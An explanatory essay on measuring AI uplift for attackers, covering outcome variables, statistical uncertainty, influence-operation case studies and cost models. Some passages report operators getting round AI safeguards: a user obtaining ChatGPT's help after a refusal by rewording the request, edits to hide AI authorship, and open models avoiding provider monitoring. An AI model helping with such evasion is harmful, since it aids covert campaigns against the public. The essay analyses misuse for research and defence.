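# Choosing the outcome variable when claiming that AI gives attackers little uplift

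## What does it mean to say AI gives attackers little uplift?

Uplift is the change in what an attacker can achieve with AI, compared with a stated alternative, such as the same attacker using an ordinary search engine. AI companies and governments try to measure it to help judge whether a model is safe to release. The question arises in hacking, biology and influence operations. In biology, the fear is that a novice could make a dangerous pathogen. Influence operations use at least some covert activity, such as a network of fake accounts, to try to sway public debate or decisions.

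Studies of influence operations, hacking and biology have each reported that AI helped little. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that five campaigns using its models "do not appear to have meaningfully increased their audience engagement or reach". Google Threat Intelligence Group examined state-backed hackers' use of the company's Gemini assistant in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) and judged AI useful to them but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks. About half had access to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots), and the study found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed a core sequence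 of tasks.

The findings from these three fields concern different outcomes. OpenAI looked at audiences, Google mainly at whether hackers were doing anything new, and Hong and colleagues at finished laboratory work. Only the laboratory trial had a matching group of people without AI.

### Outcomes, baselines and luck

The outcome variable is the quantity a study uses to decide whether AI helped. The baseline is the situation without that AI. In the laboratory trial, the outcome variable was completion of three linked tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus), and the baseline was the ordinary internet with AI tools blocked. The 76 people who worked under those conditions were the control group, meaning participants who do the same task without the AI that the researchers are testing.

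The study was a randomised trial, so chance decided who got the models. If participants had chosen for themselves, the keener or more technically confident ones might have picked AI, and any gap between the groups could have reflected their keenness or confidence. With random assignment, the groups should differ only in access to AI, apart from chance variation.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could be due to chance. One standard way to check is a test of statistical significance, which gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Here that probability was 0.759. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the probability is below 0.05, so this one was far from significant.

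A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It gives a range of plausible values for the effect, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we take the control group's 6.6% completion rate as exact, the data are compatible with AI access lowering completion to below 2% or raising it to about 17%.

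### A sum for expected harm

Why should the choice of outcome variable matter so much? A little arithmetic helps:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

number of attempts = budget ÷ cost per attempt

"Expected" here means the average over many repetitions. A hypothetical gang of fraudsters has $10,000 to spend. Each attempt costs them $100, one in a hundred works, and each success costs a victim $50,000. They can make 100 attempts and expect one success, so the expected harm is $50,000. An AI system then cuts the cost of an attempt to $10 but writes clumsier messages, so only one in two hundred works. They can now make 1,000 attempts and expect five successes, which raises the expected harm to $250,000. A researcher who measured only the success rate would correctly report that AI made each attempt half as effective, but would miss the fivefold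 increase in expected harm.

Modest gains also compound. If AI raised the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success by 30% each, expected harm would more than double, even though each increase could look modest in a separate study.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a fuller version of this sum for nine kinds of cyberattack. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, which is useful because AI might bring in people who would otherwise never have tried. They also distinguished "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) and "target uplift" (larger or better-defended victims). No single factor dominated across the nine. The structure of the sum does not depend on the particular inputs,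 but those inputs were expert guesses, most of them from language models playing experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The outcome variables that researchers actually use fall in different places on it:

| Outcome variable | Where it falls in the sum | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and engagement (how many people see a post, and how many like, share or answer it) | Chance of success and harm per success, for an influence operation | What the operation cost, and whether anybody changed their mind |
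| Cost | Cost per attempt, and so the number of attempts | Whether the attempts work |
| Speed | Cost per attempt, where working hours are the scarce budget | Whether the attempts work |
| Plan quality | Chance of success, but only as a proxy (something easier to measure that stands in for it) | Whether anybody could carry out the plan |
| Completion | Chance of success, on tasks that stand in for an attack | How many people would try, at what cost and with what damage |

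The placements are rough, and some measures straddle two terms. For instance, an operation's total audience depends on both how many posts it puts out and how each post fares. Participants in the laboratory trial could try each task as often as they liked, so the completion rate there is the chance of succeeding at least once in eight weeks, and faster work would have raised it. The table still shows why a result for one term cannot stand in for the rest. Audiences apparently did not grow for the operations OpenAI described, but OpenAI reported on the same page that all of them had used its models to produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone.

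In biology, too, the uplift depends on which outcome is measured. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews the evidence and rates uplift as large for access to information, substantial for design work, and low and uncertain for the full chain of steps to a weapon. Three research teams could each measure one of these outcomes competently and reach three different answers about whether AI helps.

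### Three situations behind one phrase

Even with the outcome variable settled, "little uplift" can describe quite different states of affairs.

The claim that AI gives attackers little uplift can mean that somebody measured the effect well and found it small. If a very large trial put the ratio of completion rates with and without AI between 0.95 and 1.05, few people would still worry about that model helping similar users with that task. The result might not hold for other tasks, models or users, though. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials. One pointed out that a misuse study has to limit the routes participants can take in order to study anything at all. Finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

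It can also mean that the study could not determine whether AI helped. That is true of the main result in the laboratory trial. Nearly everybody failed, with or without AI, and a comparison of four successes with five cannot distinguish a tool that hinders people from one that helps them a lot. Hong and colleagues say that so few completions limit what the result can show. Yet "no significant difference" sounds so much like "no difference" that it can easily be misreported that way in a headline or policy memo.

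The claim can also mean that AI had an effect, perhaps a large one, on something that was not holding attackers back. Murray and colleagues treat the chance that an attack succeeds as the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker completes three steps 90% of the time each and a fourth only 5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3.6% of the time. An AI system that made the three easy steps certain would raise this only to 5%. A system that doubled the chance of completing the hard step, from 5% to 10%, would double the success rate of the whole attack.

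In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) call such a hard step a bottleneck and recommend testing AI there first. Their main worry is that AI will make it cheap to carry out stages of an attack that used to require months of expert time.

This reading fits the influence operations fairly well. OpenAI observed that AI-written material still has to be distributed before it can reach an audience. If distribution is the bottleneck, better and cheaper text will not do much for reach. The hacking case is harder to call. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that generative AI lets attackers move "faster and at higher volume", but also that "current LLMs on their own are unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities". Whether this adds up to little uplift depends on what was limiting the hackers. Speed may not change much for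 a group that lacks skill, but it could be what a skilled group with too few staff was missing.

An argument from bottlenecks needs evidence about attackers as well as AI, and it can go out of date. Google's judgement dates from January 2025. Google's later announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, described the first case the company had identified of an attacker using a zero-day exploit (a way in through a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that the company believed AI had helped develop. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers applying AI on an "industrial" scale.

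### The trouble with the word

Some of the confusion comes from the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for trials like the laboratory one, collects definitions from leading organisations and finds that they contradict one another. Researchers at RAND, the American policy institute, use the word for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it for the help AI might give bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it in a similar sense but doesn't define how to measure it. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has applied it to how much one model improves on an earlier one, which doesn't involve human performance.

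Another complaint is that "uplift" implies that performance went up, when access to AI might leave it unchanged or make it worse. The guidelines prefer "treatment effect", the neutral term from medicine and economics. Paskov and colleagues also call "human uplift" a misnomer for this reason, but they keep it because the field has settled on it. That seems reasonable as long as everybody remembers that uplift can be zero or negative.

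"Baseline" is nearly as ambiguous. Some researchers mean a control group, and others mean a measurement of the same people before they got the AI. A before-and-after comparison alone can't show that the AI caused an improvement, because people who improve over eight weeks with a chatbot might have improved without one.

The definition of uplift matters in practice because AI companies have written the word into their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer whose danger threshold is "material uplift", beyond what public research and tools already offer, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes "material" to mean an effect that is both statistically significant and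 of meaningful size. This is a natural reading, but a small trial of a very difficult task will rarely produce a significant result, however much the model helps. A developer who ran one would probably find no material uplift and could stay below the threshold.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests rewriting any claim so that it names the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period. The laboratory result can be stated in this form. Among 153 novices over eight weeks, the rate of completing three core tasks with mid-2025 language models and the internet was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Including the interval makes it clear that the result does not prove AI doesn't help, since the data are also compatible with AI more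 than doubling the completion rate.

OpenAI's claim is harder to put in this form. It has a population, the five operations that the company disrupted over three months, and an outcome, their engagement and reach, but no effect size or comparison group. Google's claim has the same gaps. They are understandable, because a randomised trial on working propagandists or government hackers would be hard to run, but they mean that "little" in both cases is the judgement of experienced analysts rather than a measured quantity.

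## Does low engagement show that AI adds little to propaganda?

OpenAI based its 2024 judgement about audiences partly on the Breakout Scale, which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they have spread. Ben Nimmo introduced the scale in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. He has since joined OpenAI as a principal investigator, and the company's reports on influence operations usually include a rating on his scale.

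Investigators who expose an operation seldom know what the people behind it wanted, so it is hard to judge whether they succeeded. Nimmo therefore used evidence that anybody can check as soon as it appears, such as posts, news articles and public statements. Investigators count the platforms that carry the material and the communities that come across it. Platforms include social media, traditional media and celebrities' public remarks. A community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news or other content, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

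Nimmo illustrated the categories in a chapter for a handbook by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), and these examples come from it:

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that post a single message and retweet one another while other users ignore them |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
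| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, in late 2020, when its content broke out among influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela |
| Four | Mainstream media, which repeat the material uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that included two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians, who pass it on to their own followers | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, presenting leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
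| Six | A policy response or other concrete effect, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had staged |

Spread is not quite the same as audience size. A partisan Facebook page can have thousands of followers and stay in Category One because its posts reach only people who already agree with it. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because a politician's endorsement tends to prompt coverage in many outlets at once, while a pop star can reach people who don't follow the news. The 2020 version also put any operation that called for violence in Category Six. By 2022 Nimmo wanted signs that the operators could cause a real-world effect, so a vague threat would not count.

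Nimmo chose the phrase "potential impact" because measuring an operation's actual effect on a country would take far more data, and researchers could do it only afterwards. The scale assumes only that a message cannot affect people who never come across it. Nimmo sees failure to reach an audience as a sign that an operation has failed, though he does not think reaching one guarantees success.

A long campaign can also move between categories. Spamouflage spent most of its time in Category Two, with clusters of accounts retweeting one another. Then Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted a Spamouflage video about the pandemic in the United States to his 1.7 million followers. Nimmo counts that retweet as a Category Five moment and recommends rating such moments separately.

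### Ratings and audiences since 2024

None of the five operations that OpenAI disrupted in early 2024 rose above Category Two. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI's full report on them, put one in Category One. This was a Russian network that OpenAI named Bad Grammar, whose operators posted AI-written political comments from at least a dozen Telegram accounts. Very few of the comments got a like or a reply. They also usually made up a minority of the replies to any one post, so they did not drown out other people. OpenAI distinguished between "effort and effect" and saw no sign that the extra output had won extra engagement.

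Nimmo made the same point in June 2025, after OpenAI had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months. According to GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, he told reporters that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes" and that the operations had not generally won more engagement by using AI.

*Cheap Tricks*, a report by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, reached a similar conclusion about nine operations. They found that AI had let the operators work faster and on a larger scale, but that the content was poor and few real people responded to it. They also noted that Meta, after monitoring the 2024 elections, had judged AI's impact on them to be modest.

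Sadek and Fulde-Hardy relied on publicly visible engagement figures, which are not always consistent. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that used AI voiceovers to praise China, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still judged that it had failed to win organic engagement, meaning reactions from real users, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. A researcher who counted views might have called the same channels a success, although some of the views could also have been fake. CopyCop, an operation with links to Russia, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Its posts drew minimal engagement, yet VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, credited it with very high visibility.

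OpenAI's ratings have varied more in 2026. In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) placed two operations at the low end of Category Four. One defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and its posts drew single-digit engagement, but some of its articles appeared on Argentine news sites. The other promoted Russian interests in Africa and got its articles into African news outlets, many of them under the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. Both operations would have seemed unimportant if judged only by likes and shares.

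The China-linked accounts in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) did worse. Their operators posed as Americans on X to complain that data centres were raising electricity bills, and criticised American tariffs. Most posts drew little or no visible engagement, and in June OpenAI put the activity in Category One.

The International Burke Institute case came two months later. Russian operators used ChatGPT to promote the institute, a self-described "expert community". OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three and argued that its small audience mattered less than the infrastructure it had built, a credible-looking institution that the operators could use later. Engagement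 so far is a poor measure of how useful that institution could become.

OpenAI reported its first Category Five operation in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Russian operators had set up a research centre in Latin America and hired local people who did not know whom they were working for. The climb from Category Two to Category Five is weak evidence that AI propaganda had begun to work. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published material seems to have been original research by the local staff, although the operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents.

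The rating describes the whole operation, including everything its operators did without AI. It is therefore weak evidence about whether AI helped, whether the operation is rated Category Two or Category Five.

Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI originally put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it appeared to have partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM and other researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add their content to the sites. In *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two.

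### When an absent audience is good evidence

If an operation wants a mass audience and gets almost none, that is good evidence that AI gave it little uplift, even without a control group. AI cannot have added more viewers than the operation had in total.

A campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister, shows how strong this argument can be. Chinese operators launched the campaign in late 2025, and some of its accounts posted AI-generated cartoons. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit views. Tweets typically had no engagement, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Even if AI had done all the work, it could not have added many viewers to these posts. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, since one of the people involved wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. But accounts removed that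 quickly have little time to find an audience.

Engagement is also one of the few outcomes that outsiders can observe. Experimenters can test whether AI-written text persuades readers, but they have to recruit those readers. Measuring how a real campaign affected its audience is harder.

The argument from low engagement weakens as the audience grows. Stop News ran video channels with an AI-generated newsreader, and its videos drew between 87 and 63,300 views each. AI might account for nearly all of the most popular video's views or for none of them, and the view count alone cannot show which.

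Low engagement is even weaker evidence that AI adds little when a campaign depends on rare successes. Secondary Infektion almost always failed to get its forgeries noticed, but one leak became an issue in a British general election. Suppose each post has a one in 10,000 chance of a breakout like that, independently of the others. An operator who publishes 1,000 posts has about a 10% chance of at least one breakout, and one who publishes 10,000 has about a 63% chance. The typical post gets no attention in either case, so an investigator who looked at typical engagement would see no difference.

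Real campaigns probably do not work quite like that. Secondary Infektion got wide attention with newsworthy documents and a politician willing to use them, and thousands of extra comments from unknown accounts may have almost no chance of doing the same. Still, successes are rare enough that averages can mislead. One Chinese unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. Those few could account for much of whatever the unit achieved.

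### Fish Food and the missing comparison

OpenAI's most direct evidence about what drives engagement comes from an operation it called Fish Food. The accounts had links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them, each on a different X account. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference better than the AI origin of the text did.

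This comparison is helpful because the prompt, the model and the user were the same for all six tweets. It supports the view that distribution is the bottleneck, because the operators could generate as many tweets as they liked but needed a popular account to reach a large audience.

But ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so they don't show how a human-written tweet would have done on the same accounts. AI could have doubled or halved every tweet's views, and the pattern would look the same. OpenAI's inference is a sound explanation of why one AI-written tweet did better than another, but it doesn't show whether AI-written tweets do better than the ones the operators would otherwise have posted.

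Differences between accounts can also hide an effect of AI. The most popular tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views as the least popular. If AI-written posts drew 20% more views than posts an operator wrote, a researcher comparing posts across accounts like these would struggle to detect the difference.

A better study would compare posts on the same account, with AI writing a randomly chosen share of them. Nobody is likely to run it on a live Russian operation, but investigators sometimes find material for a rougher version. In 2024 OpenAI saw Spamouflage accounts on X mix AI-written comments with others that seemed to come from people writing in a foreign language. Comparing the two kinds of comment within each account would remove differences in popularity between accounts. The comparison could still be biased, since the operators might have saved AI for particular topics or for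 posts they cared about.

Comparing posts on equally popular accounts would leave out any help AI gave operators in making those accounts popular. The people behind the data-centre campaign asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. They also had it polish a report on how to build trustworthy-looking personas and gain reach on Facebook over time. The Category One rating suggests that none of this had worked by the time OpenAI banned them, but follower counts months later would be a fairer test of that help than views on any single post.

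### The operations investigators miss

Threat reports cover only the operations that somebody has caught, often early. Nimmo said in June 2025 that OpenAI had largely disrupted that spring's operations in their early stages, before they reached many real people. New accounts usually have few followers, with or without AI. Defenders are partly responsible for the low engagement in these cases, so it can't all be attributed to weak tools.

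Detection could bias the evidence in either direction. Careless operators are easier to catch. Bad Grammar's operators posted messages in which ChatGPT refused their requests, which revealed that they were using it. Both of the operations that reached Category Four in February 2026 were more careful and published articles without the em-dashes in ChatGPT's drafts, apparently to hide the text's origin. If skilful users of AI tend to escape notice, the known cases make AI look less useful than it is. But a campaign with a huge audience attracts journalists, platforms and researchers, so the most successful campaigns may be the hardest to hide. We can't tell from threat reports alone which effect is stronger.

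An AI company also has a limited view of how attackers use other companies' models. The user who reported on the Takaichi campaign had first asked ChatGPT to help plan it, and ChatGPT refused. A couple of weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's other reports described experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this. If it is true, a campaign that hardly used ChatGPT may have used a good deal of AI, and an account of ChatGPT's contribution alone would understate the role of AI.

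### Operations that do not need a crowd

Engagement is the wrong outcome to measure for a campaign meant to silence somebody. The Takaichi campaign was one of a set of covert campaigns against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad. The user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, called them "cyber special operations." The user's reports mentioned more than 100 tactics and 300 operators in one province.

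Many of the tactics targeted a single person. The operators claimed to have posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts imitating his so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI checked and found that X had restricted Hui's account and that imitators filled the top search results. The reports also described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and posing as American immigration officials to warn another dissident that their public statements had broken the law.

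None of these tactics depends on likes or shares. To find out whether they worked, a researcher would check whether the targets posted less, lost followers or gave up. The user claimed in reports that all of this had happened to some dissidents. However, the accounts of Hui and two other targets were still active at the end of November 2025.

The claims need some caution because they come from progress reports, and operators have reasons to impress their bosses. GBH reported that the people behind another Chinese operation used ChatGPT to write a performance review of their own work. OpenAI thought the operation in Argentina was designed to create the appearance of engagement rather than actual engagement. Some operators may mainly be trying to impress a manager or a paying client.

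The cyber special operations show that a campaign can cause harm that engagement doesn't measure, but they don't show how much of that harm AI caused. This user mostly had ChatGPT edit reports. According to those reports, the teams used other AI models to monitor and profile people, translate, and create content, and they attached AI-generated screenshots as "evidence" to some of their complaints to platforms. Better profiles of dissidents or more convincing fake evidence could make such a campaign more effective without increasing its views.

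Anthropic raised a related problem in April 2025, after disrupting an "influence-as-a-service" business that used fake social media personas to promote political narratives for clients. It argued that the Breakout Scale focuses on viral moments and needed to be supplemented with ways of evaluating "relationship building and community integration". A persona that spends months becoming a familiar member of a group might reach only a few hundred people and stay in Category One, but it could still change more minds than a widely shared meme.

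*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes up Anthropic's suggestion by proposing a framework that covers individual conversations between people and AI systems, integration into communities, and information inherent to the models.

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy warn that mass-produced propaganda may "poison" language models, whose developers train them on large amounts of internet text. An article that no person reads could then still influence a chatbot's answers, so the number of people who saw the original article would not limit its effect.

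These outcomes are closer to what many operators want, but they are harder to observe. Nimmo built his scale on public evidence so that other investigators could check a rating, whereas trust within a group and private conversations with a chatbot leave few public traces. Harassment may be the easiest place to start. To test whether it silences people, a researcher could compare how often targeted dissidents and similar untargeted critics post. Estimating AI's share of the effect would also require comparing campaigns that used AI with similar ones that did not.

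## What does AI change in an operator's costs and output?

Suppose a propagandist has $1,000 to spend on posts. Human writers charge $1 a post, so the money buys 1,000 posts, which get an average of five engagements (likes, shares or replies) each. With AI, a post costs $0.20, so $1,000 buys 5,000. The AI posts are a little worse and average four engagements each. Engagement per post falls by a fifth, but total engagement rises from 5,000 to 20,000, and the cost per engagement falls from $0.20 to $0.05.

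The fourfold gain depends on the operator being able to publish the extra posts and on those posts doing as well as the first ones. A platform may limit how often accounts can post. If the operator's accounts can publish only 1,000 times, AI brings in 4,000 engagements, fewer than the human writers did, though it leaves $800 unspent. Followers may also get tired of the messages, and if the average AI post gets only one engagement, the total falls back to the human writers' 5,000. Heavy posting may also attract the platform's investigators. If they remove the accounts before the 1,250th AI post, and would have left a quieter human operation alone, the operator would have gotten more engagements without AI.

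### When does a model pay for itself?

Propagandists do not publish their costs, so real figures are scarce. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) built a cost model for short social media posts from job adverts, press reports and studies of other industries. He assumed that a person reviews the AI's drafts and throws away the bad ones.

| Input | Range | Source |
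|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | Adverts and press reports about Russian operations, 2014 to 2022 |
| Posts a person writes in an hour | 5 to 25 | Press reports about the same operations |
| How much faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post | 2 to 10 times | Studies of programmers using AI |
| Cost of running the model, per draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | AI companies' prices in 2023, with an allowance for operators who run their own models |
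| Share of drafts that are usable | Any value from 0 to 1 | Left open |

The saving is the cost of a human-written post minus the cost of a usable AI post:

saving per usable post = (wage ÷ posts written per hour) − (wage ÷ drafts reviewed per hour + model cost per draft) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

At the middle of each range, a worker paid $5.47 an hour writes 15 posts an hour, at about 36 cents each. The same worker can review 90 AI drafts an hour, at about 6 cents each plus 1 cent for the model. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, a usable post costs about 9 cents and the operator saves 27 cents. If only one draft in ten is usable, a usable post costs about 71 cents, so having the worker write posts is cheaper.

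Because wages make up most of the cost, AI saves money roughly when reviewing all the drafts needed to get a usable one takes less time than writing one by hand. An operator who reviews six times as fast as they write needs slightly more than one usable draft in six to save money.

Musser then drew 10,000 random combinations of the inputs. On average, AI started to save money once 25% of its drafts were usable, and 95% of the break-even points fell between 12% and 51%. With 75% usable, an operator who published 10 million posts would save about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Some real campaigns appear to have been that large. Musser estimated from Twitter's disclosures that networks linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than 10 million tweets before the end of 2021.

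Musser used the prices OpenAI and Cohere charged in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most powerful model. Those prices are out of date, but cheaper models would hardly change his result because running the model cost only about a cent per draft. Reviewers' wages affect the result much more. If an operator publishes drafts unread, the cost per post falls from an average of 44 cents for human writing to about 1 cent.

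Musser also asked whether an AI company could make propaganda unprofitable by monitoring its users and banning offenders. He assumed that replacing a banned account would take half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, costing the operator about $7 on average. If human writing were the only alternative, and 75% of drafts were usable, the company would have to detect misuse in about 4% of outputs, or roughly one in 25 drafts, to remove the incentive to use its model. Detection rates below 0.1% would add almost nothing to the operator's costs.

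Open-source models make monitoring a much weaker defence, since a propagandist can download one and run it unobserved. If no open model were available, ideal monitoring could add up to roughly $3.5 million to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign. If an open model were 90% as reliable as the monitored one, and both produced usable drafts more than half the time, monitoring could add less than $250,000 before the operator switched to it.

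The model covers only the cost of writing. Musser notes that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more. In the $1,000 example, suppose each post also uses up $1 worth of accounts. The budget then covers 500 human posts or 833 AI posts, and the total engagement from AI posts falls from four times the human total to about 1.3 times.

Staffing at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind many of the 2016 election posts, suggests that writing can be a small part of the work. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. At Musser's slowest rate of five posts an hour, five people could have written 1,000 posts in a 40-hour week. The items included blogs, memes and fake personas, which take longer than tweets, and the count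 may be incomplete. Even so, cheaper text alone would not cut such an operation's costs by 70%.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, an operation that switched to AI partway through. DCWeekly posed as an American news site with invented journalists, and the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian campaign. It seems to have existed mainly to make false stories look credible. One story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it. The site's other articles mostly served to make it look genuine.

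Until September 2023, DCWeekly's operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. From 20 September they had a language model rewrite articles, many from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the word-for-word copying stopped and an article published that day included a statement that GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles included the model's notes about the slant the operators had requested. These mistakes suggest nobody read the articles carefully before publication, so DCWeekly may have been close to Musser's fully automated case.

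Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, its daily output was 2.4 times as high as in its busier months before the switch. They chose those months as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with that slump would have exaggerated the gain.

Wack and colleagues also found more variety in the articles. They used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and estimate each article's mix of topics. They then calculated the entropy of each mix, which is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the mix becomes more even. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is a slightly odd measure of a site's breadth, since a site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero. But the wider range of sources also suggests that the site became broader.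 Coverage also shifted towards guns, crime and international news, and the increase in guns and crime remained after they accounted for mentions of Ukraine and Israel.

To find out whether quality had suffered, they showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults. They picked ten articles at random from each period and asked readers how far they agreed with the main claim. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above that of people who hadn't read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. These results make a large loss of quality unlikely, at least for this topic, though they don't prove that the articles were equally persuasive. The AI's articles were also being compared with ones that professional partisan writers had produced.

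The operators probably produced more because AI eased a shortage of suitable articles to copy, which fits Wack and colleagues' account. Saving writing time is a less likely explanation, because copying an article takes almost none. The hyperpartisan sites published a limited number of articles on a limited range of subjects. With AI, the operators could take a neutral article from a mainstream outlet and add the slant themselves. They also had the model score articles for importance, which may have sped up selection. Musser's formula would not have captured this gain, because it compares AI with people who write every post themselves.

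A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase AI caused. Wack and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in output at the switch, which helps to rule out a trend that was already under way, but the test can't separate AI from anything else that changed at about the same time. The operators might have received more money in September and spent some of it on AI and some on staff. They also changed their sources when they adopted AI, and the Hamas attack on Israel came less than three weeks later, giving every news site more to publish. Wack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude other changes inside the operation. A comparison with similar sites that the same people ran without AI over the same months would help, because a bigger budget or a busy news month would probably have raised output there too.

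The article count does not show that DCWeekly influenced more people. But most of the site's articles were there for appearance, so the count may still be a more relevant outcome than engagement with each article.

### Equal persuasion at a lower price

Experimenters can measure influence more directly by asking people what they think before or after they read something. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues did this with 8,221 Americans in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from real Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3, a now-outdated model, write articles making the same points. Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

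A little human help closed the gap between GPT-3's articles and the original propaganda. Two of the 18 AI articles failed to make the intended point, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the figure for the original propaganda. When the researchers improved GPT-3's instructions and counted only the most persuasive of its three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That last figure probably overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers used the survey results to choose the articles, while a propagandist would have to guess in advance which ones would be most persuasive.

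Unedited GPT-3 gave propagandists negative uplift if persuasion is the only outcome measured. Its articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points, compared with 23 for the original articles, so the GPT-3 articles were about 83% as effective. But a propagandist who pays by the article gets more persuasion per dollar of writing budget whenever an AI article costs less than 83% of a human one. If the two kinds of article were equally persuasive, a persuasion test would show no difference, but any saving would still be uplift because the operator could publish more for the same money or the same amount for less.

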